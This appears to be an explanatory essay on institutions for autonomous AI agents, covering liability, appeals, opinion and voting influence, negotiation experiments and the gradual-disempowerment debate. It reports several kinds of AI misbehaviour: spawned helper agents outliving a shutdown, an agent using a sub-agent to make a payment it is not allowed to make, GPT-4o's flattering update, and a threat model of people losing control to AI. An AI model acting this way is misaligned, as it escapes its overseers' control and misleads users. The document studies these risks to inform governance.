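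Even if every agent has an identifier, an operator can abandon a banned agent and start an identical one under a new name. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* therefore places responsibility on operators, so that a ban would apply to all of an operator's agents, including future ones. This works only if the institution verifies who the operators are, which Wikipedia couldn't do with TomWikiAssist. Such checks also exclude people with good reasons to stay anonymous, so they suit a bank better than an encyclopedia.

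When someone shuts down an agent that has started other agents, those helpers may keep running. Reid and colleagues recommend passing every shutdown order on to the helpers, giving each agent a time limit, and capping how many can run at once. Helpers should also have narrower permissions than the agent that started them. Otherwise an agent that isn't allowed to make a payment could have another agent make it.

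### Records and liability

A useful record includes what each agent received, inferred and did, because a failure may result from a reasonable inference based on a bad message. AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, already requires such logs, according to Reid and colleagues. The EU's AI Act has similar requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, and also requires that people be able to oversee, override and stop them. In January 2026, Singapore published a framework specifically for agents.

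Knowing what an AI agent did doesn't settle whether its operator is liable. Air Canada's website chatbot gave a grieving customer wrong information about discounted fares, and the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected that argument and ordered Air Canada to compensate the customer.

Anita Srinivasan (2026) argues on the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog that the liability rules now being prepared assume a single agent, although an agent may divide a request among agents built by different companies. If a traveller's agent hires a booking agent, which hires a hotel agent, and the room turns out not to exist, each operator can blame the instructions it received. One solution would be to make the company that dealt with the customer liable for the whole job and let it recover the money from the others, as a builder does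 with subcontractors.

Responsibility for diffuse harm is harder to assign, because there may be no faulty instruction to trace. Reid and colleagues suggest deciding beforehand which role answers for which outcome, so that responsibility doesn't depend on finding a decisive mistake afterwards. The law could also treat the whole group of agents as a single actor, as it does a company. In *Q&A*, Franklin and Rachman (2026) raise this idea in an interview with the philosopher Christian List, who helped develop the theory that companies and states are agents in their own right. But unlike a company, a loose group of agents usually has no money to pay compensation, so courts would still have to find the operators.

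### Appeals, and harm with no single author

People need a way to challenge a decision even if nobody broke a rule. European data protection law lets them contest certain fully automated decisions and ask for a person to intervene. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* argues that appeals should go to an independent reviewer, because one that shares the original judge's bias will probably confirm the mistake.

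An appeal normally corrects only one case. If 3 percent of the 1,000 people harmed by the shared fault appeal and win, 30 receive the right decision and 970 still have the wrong one. A successful appeal should therefore start a search for similar cases, so that the other people harmed don't each have to complain. With good records, the benefits office could find and reopen every case that the same version of the model decided for the same reason.

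This works when one organisation runs all the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish this case from a shared platform, where several organisations accept common rules, and from the open internet, where no one is in charge. On a platform, the operator can exclude agents, settle disputes and require records. On the open internet, an organisation can protect itself but can't repair what other people's agents have done.

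In *Governance by Design*, Ruan (2026) examined how far the open population of agents built with OpenClaw had developed its own institutions. Of 64 functions that Ruan considered necessary, such as resolving disputes and enforcing rules, at most 19 percent existed in some form. The list comes from a mid-twentieth-century theory of what every society needs, and Ruan works for a foundation with an interest in the field, so the percentage does not measure danger. The more informative finding is that developers had built technical infrastructure but almost no active governance.

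Baronchelli explains that permission from each owner doesn't fill this gap. Owners authorise their agents to strike bargains, but thousands of bargains together produce going prices and standard terms that nobody authorised, and those terms limit what everyone can agree to afterwards. Baronchelli asks whether a person harmed by such an outcome can reach someone with the authority to put it right. Baronchelli thinks the most likely future is a few platforms that each control their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them. A better model would be financial markets, in which different institutions hold different powers.

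The flash crash of 2010 shows how institutions can correct an outcome that no single trader chose. Some shares reached absurd prices during the crash. The exchanges afterwards cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 percent away from those before the crash, which they could do because they had a record of every trade and the authority to undo it. Regulators also introduced automatic pauses for shares whose prices move too fast.

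## Who gains and who loses influence

Some influence is written into rules, such as an exchange's power to cancel trades, but most comes from being listened to, from votes that move together or from skill at bargaining. Two simple models, one for groups that talk until they agree and one for groups that vote, show how to calculate how far one participant can change the collective result.

### Being listened to

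In 1974, the statistician Morris DeGroot published the model for groups that talk. Each member starts with a numerical opinion. In every round, members replace their opinion with a weighted average of the opinions they listen to, usually including their own. The weights never change. If a chain of listeners connects every member to every other, the opinions normally converge on one number.

Suppose Ana, Ben and an AI agent are estimating how many weeks a repair will take, and they weigh one another's opinions like this:

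| Who is listening | Weight on Ana | Weight on Ben | Weight on the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Ben | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| The agent | 10% | 10% | 80% |

Their opening estimates are 6, 12 and 18 weeks. After one round the estimates are 11.4, 13.8 and 16.2, and after three rounds they are 14.4, 14.8 and 15.2. They all end at 15, whereas the plain average of the opening estimates is 12.

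The final number is also a weighted average of the opening opinions, and each member's weight in it is that member's influence. This influence equals the sum, over everyone who listens to the member (including the member), of the listener's own influence times the weight the listener gives that member. If Ana and Ben each have influence *a* and the agent has influence *g*, then *g* = 0.4*a* + 0.4*a* + 0.8*g*, so *g* = 4*a*. The three influences add up to 1, so Ana and Ben have one sixth each and the agent has two thirds.

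The agent has that much influence because it gives little weight to Ana's and Ben's estimates, even though they give its estimate a weight of only 40 percent. If it gave each of theirs a weight of 30 percent, its influence would fall to 40 percent and the group would settle at 12.6 weeks. An agent's influence can depend as much on how readily it revises its estimates as on how often people consult it.

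Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, asked when a large group of this kind arrives at the truth. They assumed that members' initial opinions are right on average and have independent errors. Under these assumptions, the group's final opinion converges on the truth as the group grows if and only if the influence of the most influential member shrinks towards zero. A small set of members to whom everyone gives some attention, even indirectly, is enough to prevent this.

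An agent that everyone consults is such a member. Suppose 1,000 people replace Ana and Ben, each still giving the agent a weight of 40 percent, while the agent gives all of them together 20 percent. The agent's influence is still two thirds, as it would be with a million people. If its opening estimate is no better than anyone else's, the group is only about as accurate as 2.25 independent judges. A much more accurate agent might deserve that influence, but the group would still have no way to average out the agent's mistakes.

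The model is crude because, as Golub and Jackson acknowledge, its members never notice when they hear the same information twice and never change whom they trust. *Non-Bayesian Social Learning with Heterogeneous and Time-Varying Aggregation Rules* (2026) lets the weights depend on what members currently believe. For example, members might listen less to an agent whose view is far from everyone else's. The agent's influence would then change with the topic and the state of the discussion.

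### An AI that learns from the people it advises

The agent in the repair example had an opinion of its own. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds a different kind of AI to DeGroot's model. This AI starts with no information and forms its answers from people's beliefs. Its answers then influence those beliefs, which become its next training data.

Their main case is a society with a majority and a minority, each talking mostly among its own members. In an example with invented figures, the majority is two thirds of the population, and two people are five times as likely to be linked if they belong to the same group. Everyone gives the AI a weight of 20 percent, and each of its new answers is half its old answer and half current opinion. The equations then give the following results.

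| Situation | Majority's share of influence |
|---|---|
| Everyone's information counts equally | 67% |
| No AI | 76% |
| AI with 90% of its training weight on the majority | 82% |
| AI with 60% of its training weight on the majority | 69% |

Segregation alone gives the majority more than its fair share of influence, because minority members hear the majority's views more often than majority members hear the minority's. An AI trained mostly on the majority increases the imbalance, while one that gives the minority extra weight nearly corrects it. But this correction suits only this society. If the two groups mixed freely, the majority would have exactly its fair share without AI, and the AI with 60 percent would reduce that share to 65 percent.

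Nobody knows a real society's network that precisely, so Acemoglu and colleagues asked whether any training weights help across a wide range of networks and patterns of use. Some do if the AI updates slowly enough, but practically none do if it updates too quickly, because it keeps learning from opinions it has just shaped. Using separate AIs for separate topics, each trained on the people with first-hand knowledge, always improved on having no AI. Replacing them with a single AI made the society less accurate on at least one topic.

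These theorems apply to a society where nobody learns anything new after the start and the AI has only the information people give it. Real models often have information that their users lack, which the theory leaves out. The theory is more convincing as a warning about questions that depend on local knowledge, such as which bridge floods first.

### Deciding a vote

A natural measure of a voter's influence is the chance of being decisive, meaning that the result would change if that voter switched sides. Suppose 100 people vote on a motion that fails if there is a tie, and each is equally likely to vote either way, independently of the rest. A voter is decisive only if exactly 50 of the other 99 vote in favour, which happens about 8 percent of the time.

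Now suppose 20 of the 100 are copies of one agent and always vote alike. If at least 51 of the other 80 voters are in favour, the motion passes without the copies, and if 30 or fewer are, it fails even with them. The copies decide the result in all other cases, which are about 97 percent of the total. Each of the other 80 voters now changes the result only about 0.7 percent of the time. The copies have almost complete control with a fifth of the votes because 80 people who vote independently rarely produce a margin of 20.

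Unlike coin tosses, real voters can lean one way. If each of the other voters has a 60 percent chance of favouring the motion, a single voter is decisive only 1.3 percent of the time, while the bloc still decides about 70 percent of votes. Other blocs, such as political parties, can also cancel one another out. Twenty people who all vote as the same chatbot suggests also form a bloc.

### Operators who run many agents

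*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin et al., 2025) distinguishes three ways access to agents can be unequal: whether people have an agent at all, how good it is, and how many they can run.

The number of agents matters most in institutions that count participants. An operator with 20 accounts gets 20 votes, and the campaigns that sent millions of fake comments on net neutrality took advantage of the same kind of counting. Markets are less vulnerable because an operator who divides $1,000 among 20 accounts can buy no more contracts than with one. But markets have this protection only because they weight traders by money, which gives rich traders more influence than poor ones.

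Copying would be a harder problem if the copies deserved votes of their own. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom raised the issue in their 2021 essay *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, about software minds whose interests matter morally. A human population takes decades to double, but a software population could double as fast as someone could supply computers. Suppose a town with 1,000 voters gives the vote to one such mind and its copies, and each of them copies itself once a day. After ten days there are 1,024 of them, enough to outvote everyone else.

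A society that allows digital minds to be copied freely can't give every mind an equal vote without letting whoever owns the most computers win elections. It could limit copying, but for digital minds this would be a limit on having children. It could divide the original's vote among the copies, which removes any voting advantage from making them, but a copy that has lived its own life for ten years might then have a thousandth of a vote because of a decision it never made. A waiting period before new copies can vote would only postpone the problem.

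No AI agent has the right to vote today, and it is unsettled whether any has interests that matter morally. The practical problem for now is operators who pass their agents off as people.

### Proving that someone is a person

Proof-of-personhood schemes are meant to give each person exactly one credential. In 2024 Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and many co-authors proposed a version that would let holders prove to a website that they are a person without revealing which one. The website would detect if the same person tried to open a second account, but two websites could not match their records to find visitors they had in common.

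An issuer still has to make sure that nobody gets two credentials, and every method of checking has a cost.

| How the issuer checks | Main cost |
|---|---|
| Official documents | Excludes people without papers and lets governments decide who counts as a person online |
| Iris scans | People have to trust the issuer with something about their body that they can't change |
| Vouching by existing members | Newcomers with few contacts can't get in, and friends can vouch for people who don't exist |
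| Gatherings held everywhere at the same time | Difficult for carers, shift workers and people who can't travel |

Checking for duplicates also requires an extremely accurate scan, because the issuer has to compare each newcomer with everyone already registered. If a scanner confuses two different people once in a million comparisons, a newcomer to a register of ten million will match about ten strangers. This is one reason World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, scans irises instead of faces. Kenya suspended World's scans in 2023, and Spain's data protection authority did the same in 2024.

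Even a perfect credential shows only that a person exists, not that they made the decision. If people will rent out their credentials for $5 each, an operator who has one credential can assemble a bloc of 20 for $95. Issuers can make this more expensive by requiring a new scan before every important vote, but then honest voters have to be scanned too. People might also openly let agents use their credentials. The scheme would then not keep agents out, but it would still limit each person to one vote, which is what matters most in an election.

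### When one side has the better agent

The quality of an agent matters most when it deals directly with another agent. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 of the company's employees for a week in December 2025. Each person had $100 to spend, and nobody could intervene once the bargaining began. The company ran the market four times in parallel, and in two of the runs it randomly assigned each person an agent based on either Claude Opus 4.5, then its most capable model, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest.

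People with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. For the same item, sellers with Opus received $2.68 more and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less, in a market where the average price was about $20. A broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 in one run and $38 in another because the seller had a different model.

People represented by the weaker agent, Haiku, didn't notice the disadvantage. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Across the two mixed runs, 28 people had each model once. Of these, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku got them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Baronchelli points out that people could see the deal they got but not the one they might have got.

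The participants were colleagues who volunteered, and the market wasn't very competitive. The price comparison covers only completed deals, so it may overstate the advantage if Opus was also better at finding good opportunities. Both models are now old. Anthropic also earns more when customers choose a stronger model. Still, because the models were assigned at random, this is unusually good evidence that the agent caused the difference.

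Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, found a more complicated pattern in 9,840 simulated negotiations. A buyer and a seller bargained over a quantity and a payment, and only the buyer knew how much customers wanted. The agents ran on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba.

Greater capability mainly helped agents avoid contracts that lost money. The weakest class of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of negotiations, compared with 0.6 percent for the middle class and none for the best. The split of the gains depended more on which company made the model than on how capable it was. When the same model played both sides, the buyer got an average of 40 percent of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's Qwen models. The best Qwen model kept only 27 percent when it sold to the other companies'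 best models. Replacing OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the buyer with the company's weaker GPT-5-mini lowered the buyer's share only from 37.9 to 35.2 percent.

The division depended even more on how patient the instructions told each side to be, which accounted for 90 percent of the variation that the design could explain. In Project Deal, telling agents to bargain aggressively had no clear effect. The two findings are compatible because a tough tone doesn't change what an agent will accept, while patience lets it hold out for more. Someone with a weaker agent may therefore be able to offset part of the disadvantage with better instructions.

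In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told some negotiating agents what their opponents valued. The agents understood this information but did not reliably get better terms, and the final agreements depended heavily on the opening offers. A shop's agent with a customer's whole purchase history may therefore gain little from it for now, though better models could easily change that.

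Small disadvantages will also add up if agents bargain much more often than people do. Tomašev and colleagues expect "high-frequency negotiation", by analogy with high-frequency trading. Losing $2.50 on each purchase costs $25 a year over ten purchases, but $2,500 over a thousand small ones.

People without any agent may fare worst. Baronchelli cites a study by Laurito and colleagues in which language models chose between comparable products or academic papers. The models favoured descriptions written by a language model over those written by a person, and did so more than human evaluators did. If an agent reads job applications, an applicant who writes without help could lose to an equally qualified applicant who used a language model.

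### Providers that change many agents at once

The companies that make the models can affect more decisions than any operator. If 300 of the 1,000 members of a forecasting site rely on the same model, and an update makes them all raise a probability by 10 points, the site's average rises by 3 points. A single member who raises a forecast by 10 points moves the average by 0.01 points.

Something similar happened on a much larger scale in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that most ChatGPT users had at the time. The updated model began to flatter people and endorse their bad ideas. Hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT every week, and none of them had chosen the change. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

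The market for models is concentrated. The investment firm Menlo Ventures, which owns a stake in Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic received 40 percent of companies' spending on access to language models, OpenAI 27 percent and Google 21 percent. Economists often measure concentration by adding the squares of companies' percentage shares. The squares of these three shares alone add up to 2,770, and American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. The estimate is a year old and relies on a survey of American companies, so it is weak evidence about consumers or other countries. Spending is also a poor measure of influence, since a cheap model may make many more decisions per dollar.

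Operators who download an open model can avoid unwanted updates by keeping the same version for as long as they like. With other models, they can keep a version only as long as the provider offers it. A company that switches providers for its purchasing software, even for technical reasons, may also change its negotiating position. In Liang and Xu's negotiations between the best models of different companies, 7 to 18 percent of the gains moved from one side to the other when the models swapped the roles of buyer and seller.

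### Gradual disempowerment

So far the gains and losses have been between people, or between people and companies. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people as a whole could lose their influence over the institutions they live under, without any sudden takeover by AI. Their argument has six premises:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
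2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work. In the United States, consumers account for about 70 percent of economic output as buyers, and workers receive about 60 percent of it as pay.
3. If AI replaces that work, both kinds of control weaken. Strikes lose their force, and a government that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to keep citizens satisfied. States that live on oil revenue already show this tendency.
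4. Where these systems already reward harmful results, such as addictive entertainment, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Problems in one system spread to the others. Companies can spend their profits on lobbying, and if the state makes up for lost wages by paying everyone an income, it gains power over everyone.
6. If all these systems drift away from human interests together, people could permanently lose control over resources and decisions, and perhaps even the means to survive.

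Competition is enough to shift influence from people to AI, even if no AI plots against anyone, because a firm or country that keeps people in charge may lose to one that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop this shift.

In the most detailed reply, *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, Tom Davidson accepts that human work may lose its value but argues that people would still own the companies and machines. The income would go to these owners, and AI could invest it for them. On this view, the likely result is extreme power for a small number of people. Davidson doubts that the heads of a few governments and AI companies would let themselves lose power too if they had honest AI advisers to warn them. He guesses that a world where AI does what its developers intend and all humans still lose power is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration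 of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Who gains influence depends largely on whether formal ownership and office would continue to bring real control. Defenders of the original argument point to Britain, where officials still collect taxes in the king's name although he has almost no say in how the government spends them. Sceptics answer that kings didn't lose their power quietly. One English king was executed and another deposed, and later ones had good reason to give way. Both sides have a point about the history, but at no time in it could a ruler's staff do without human beings altogether.

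They also disagree about culture. Davidson expects people with money to keep choosing what they watch and read, and to imitate those who are visibly doing well. The objection is that people's tastes come largely from the culture around them, so whoever produces most of it can change what people want.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) draws on sociology to criticise Kulveit and colleagues' argument. Jedlička objects that it includes the feedback that makes matters worse but leaves out the feedback that would slow the decline, and so depicts a society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička expects people to organise, resist and fight over AI, possibly before it is powerful enough to displace them. Wikipedia's editors reacted to TomWikiAssist within weeks, which supports this view on a small scale. But they are volunteers who don't lose income if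 a rival publishes more articles, and Kulveit and colleagues' argument is mainly about organisations that can lose income to competitors.

People also disagree about whether losing influence would be bad. In a comment on Kulveit's forum post about the paper, Matthew Barnett observed that groups often lose relative power as economies grow. The aristocracy did during the industrial revolution, and few people regret it. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people grow richer while controlling a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to afford food and land. Barnett's comparison is a fair challenge to the claim that relative disempowerment would be a tragedy, but it gives no reason to worry less about absolute disempowerment.

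The argument is a forecast from theory and historical comparison, and small-group experiments could not confirm it. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of economic output that goes to AI and the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI. Counting people's formal rights would not be enough, because in the example with 100 voters, the 80 independent voters lost about nine tenths of their chance to decide anything even though they kept all their votes.

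### Help that only the rich could afford

The opposite case starts from how unequal influence already is. A landlord can pay for a lawyer, which most tenants can't do. If a tenant wants to recover a $400 deposit and a lawyer would charge $900, hiring one makes no sense even if she is sure to win. With an agent that costs $2, the claim is worth making even if she has only a 10 percent chance, because she would recover $40 on average. A landlord who knows this may return the deposit without a dispute.

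*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) accepts that people with weak agents may lose to people with strong ones, but argues that agents could greatly reduce the power imbalance between online platforms and their users. A person's own agent could compare offers across shops and ignore the advertising. But platforms have a reason to keep such agents out. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over an agent that shopped on Amazon's site for customers.

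How much a cheap agent helps depends on the task. A tenant who needs to understand her lease, or a patient who needs to fill in a benefit claim, gains from a competent agent even if other people have a better one. In a negotiation over a fixed sum, one side's gain is the other's loss, so the gap remains if everyone's agents improve. Liang and Xu's results suggest that people can still avoid the worst outcomes at low cost, since mid-tier models almost never accepted a contract that lost money.

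This supports giving everyone a basic agent, one of two remedies that *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* mentions. The other is a system of certificates that lets agents choose to deal only with agents of similar ability. Certificates could work for people selling used bicycles to each other, but they would be little use to a tenant, who can't choose a landlord by how capable the landlord's agent is.

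A basic agent also has to act in its user's interest. If a shop or an advertiser pays for it, a customer will find it hard to tell whether it is trying to get the best price, just as the people with Haiku struggled to tell what they had missed. A consumer organisation could check by sending the same shopping list through several agents every month and publishing what each one paid.
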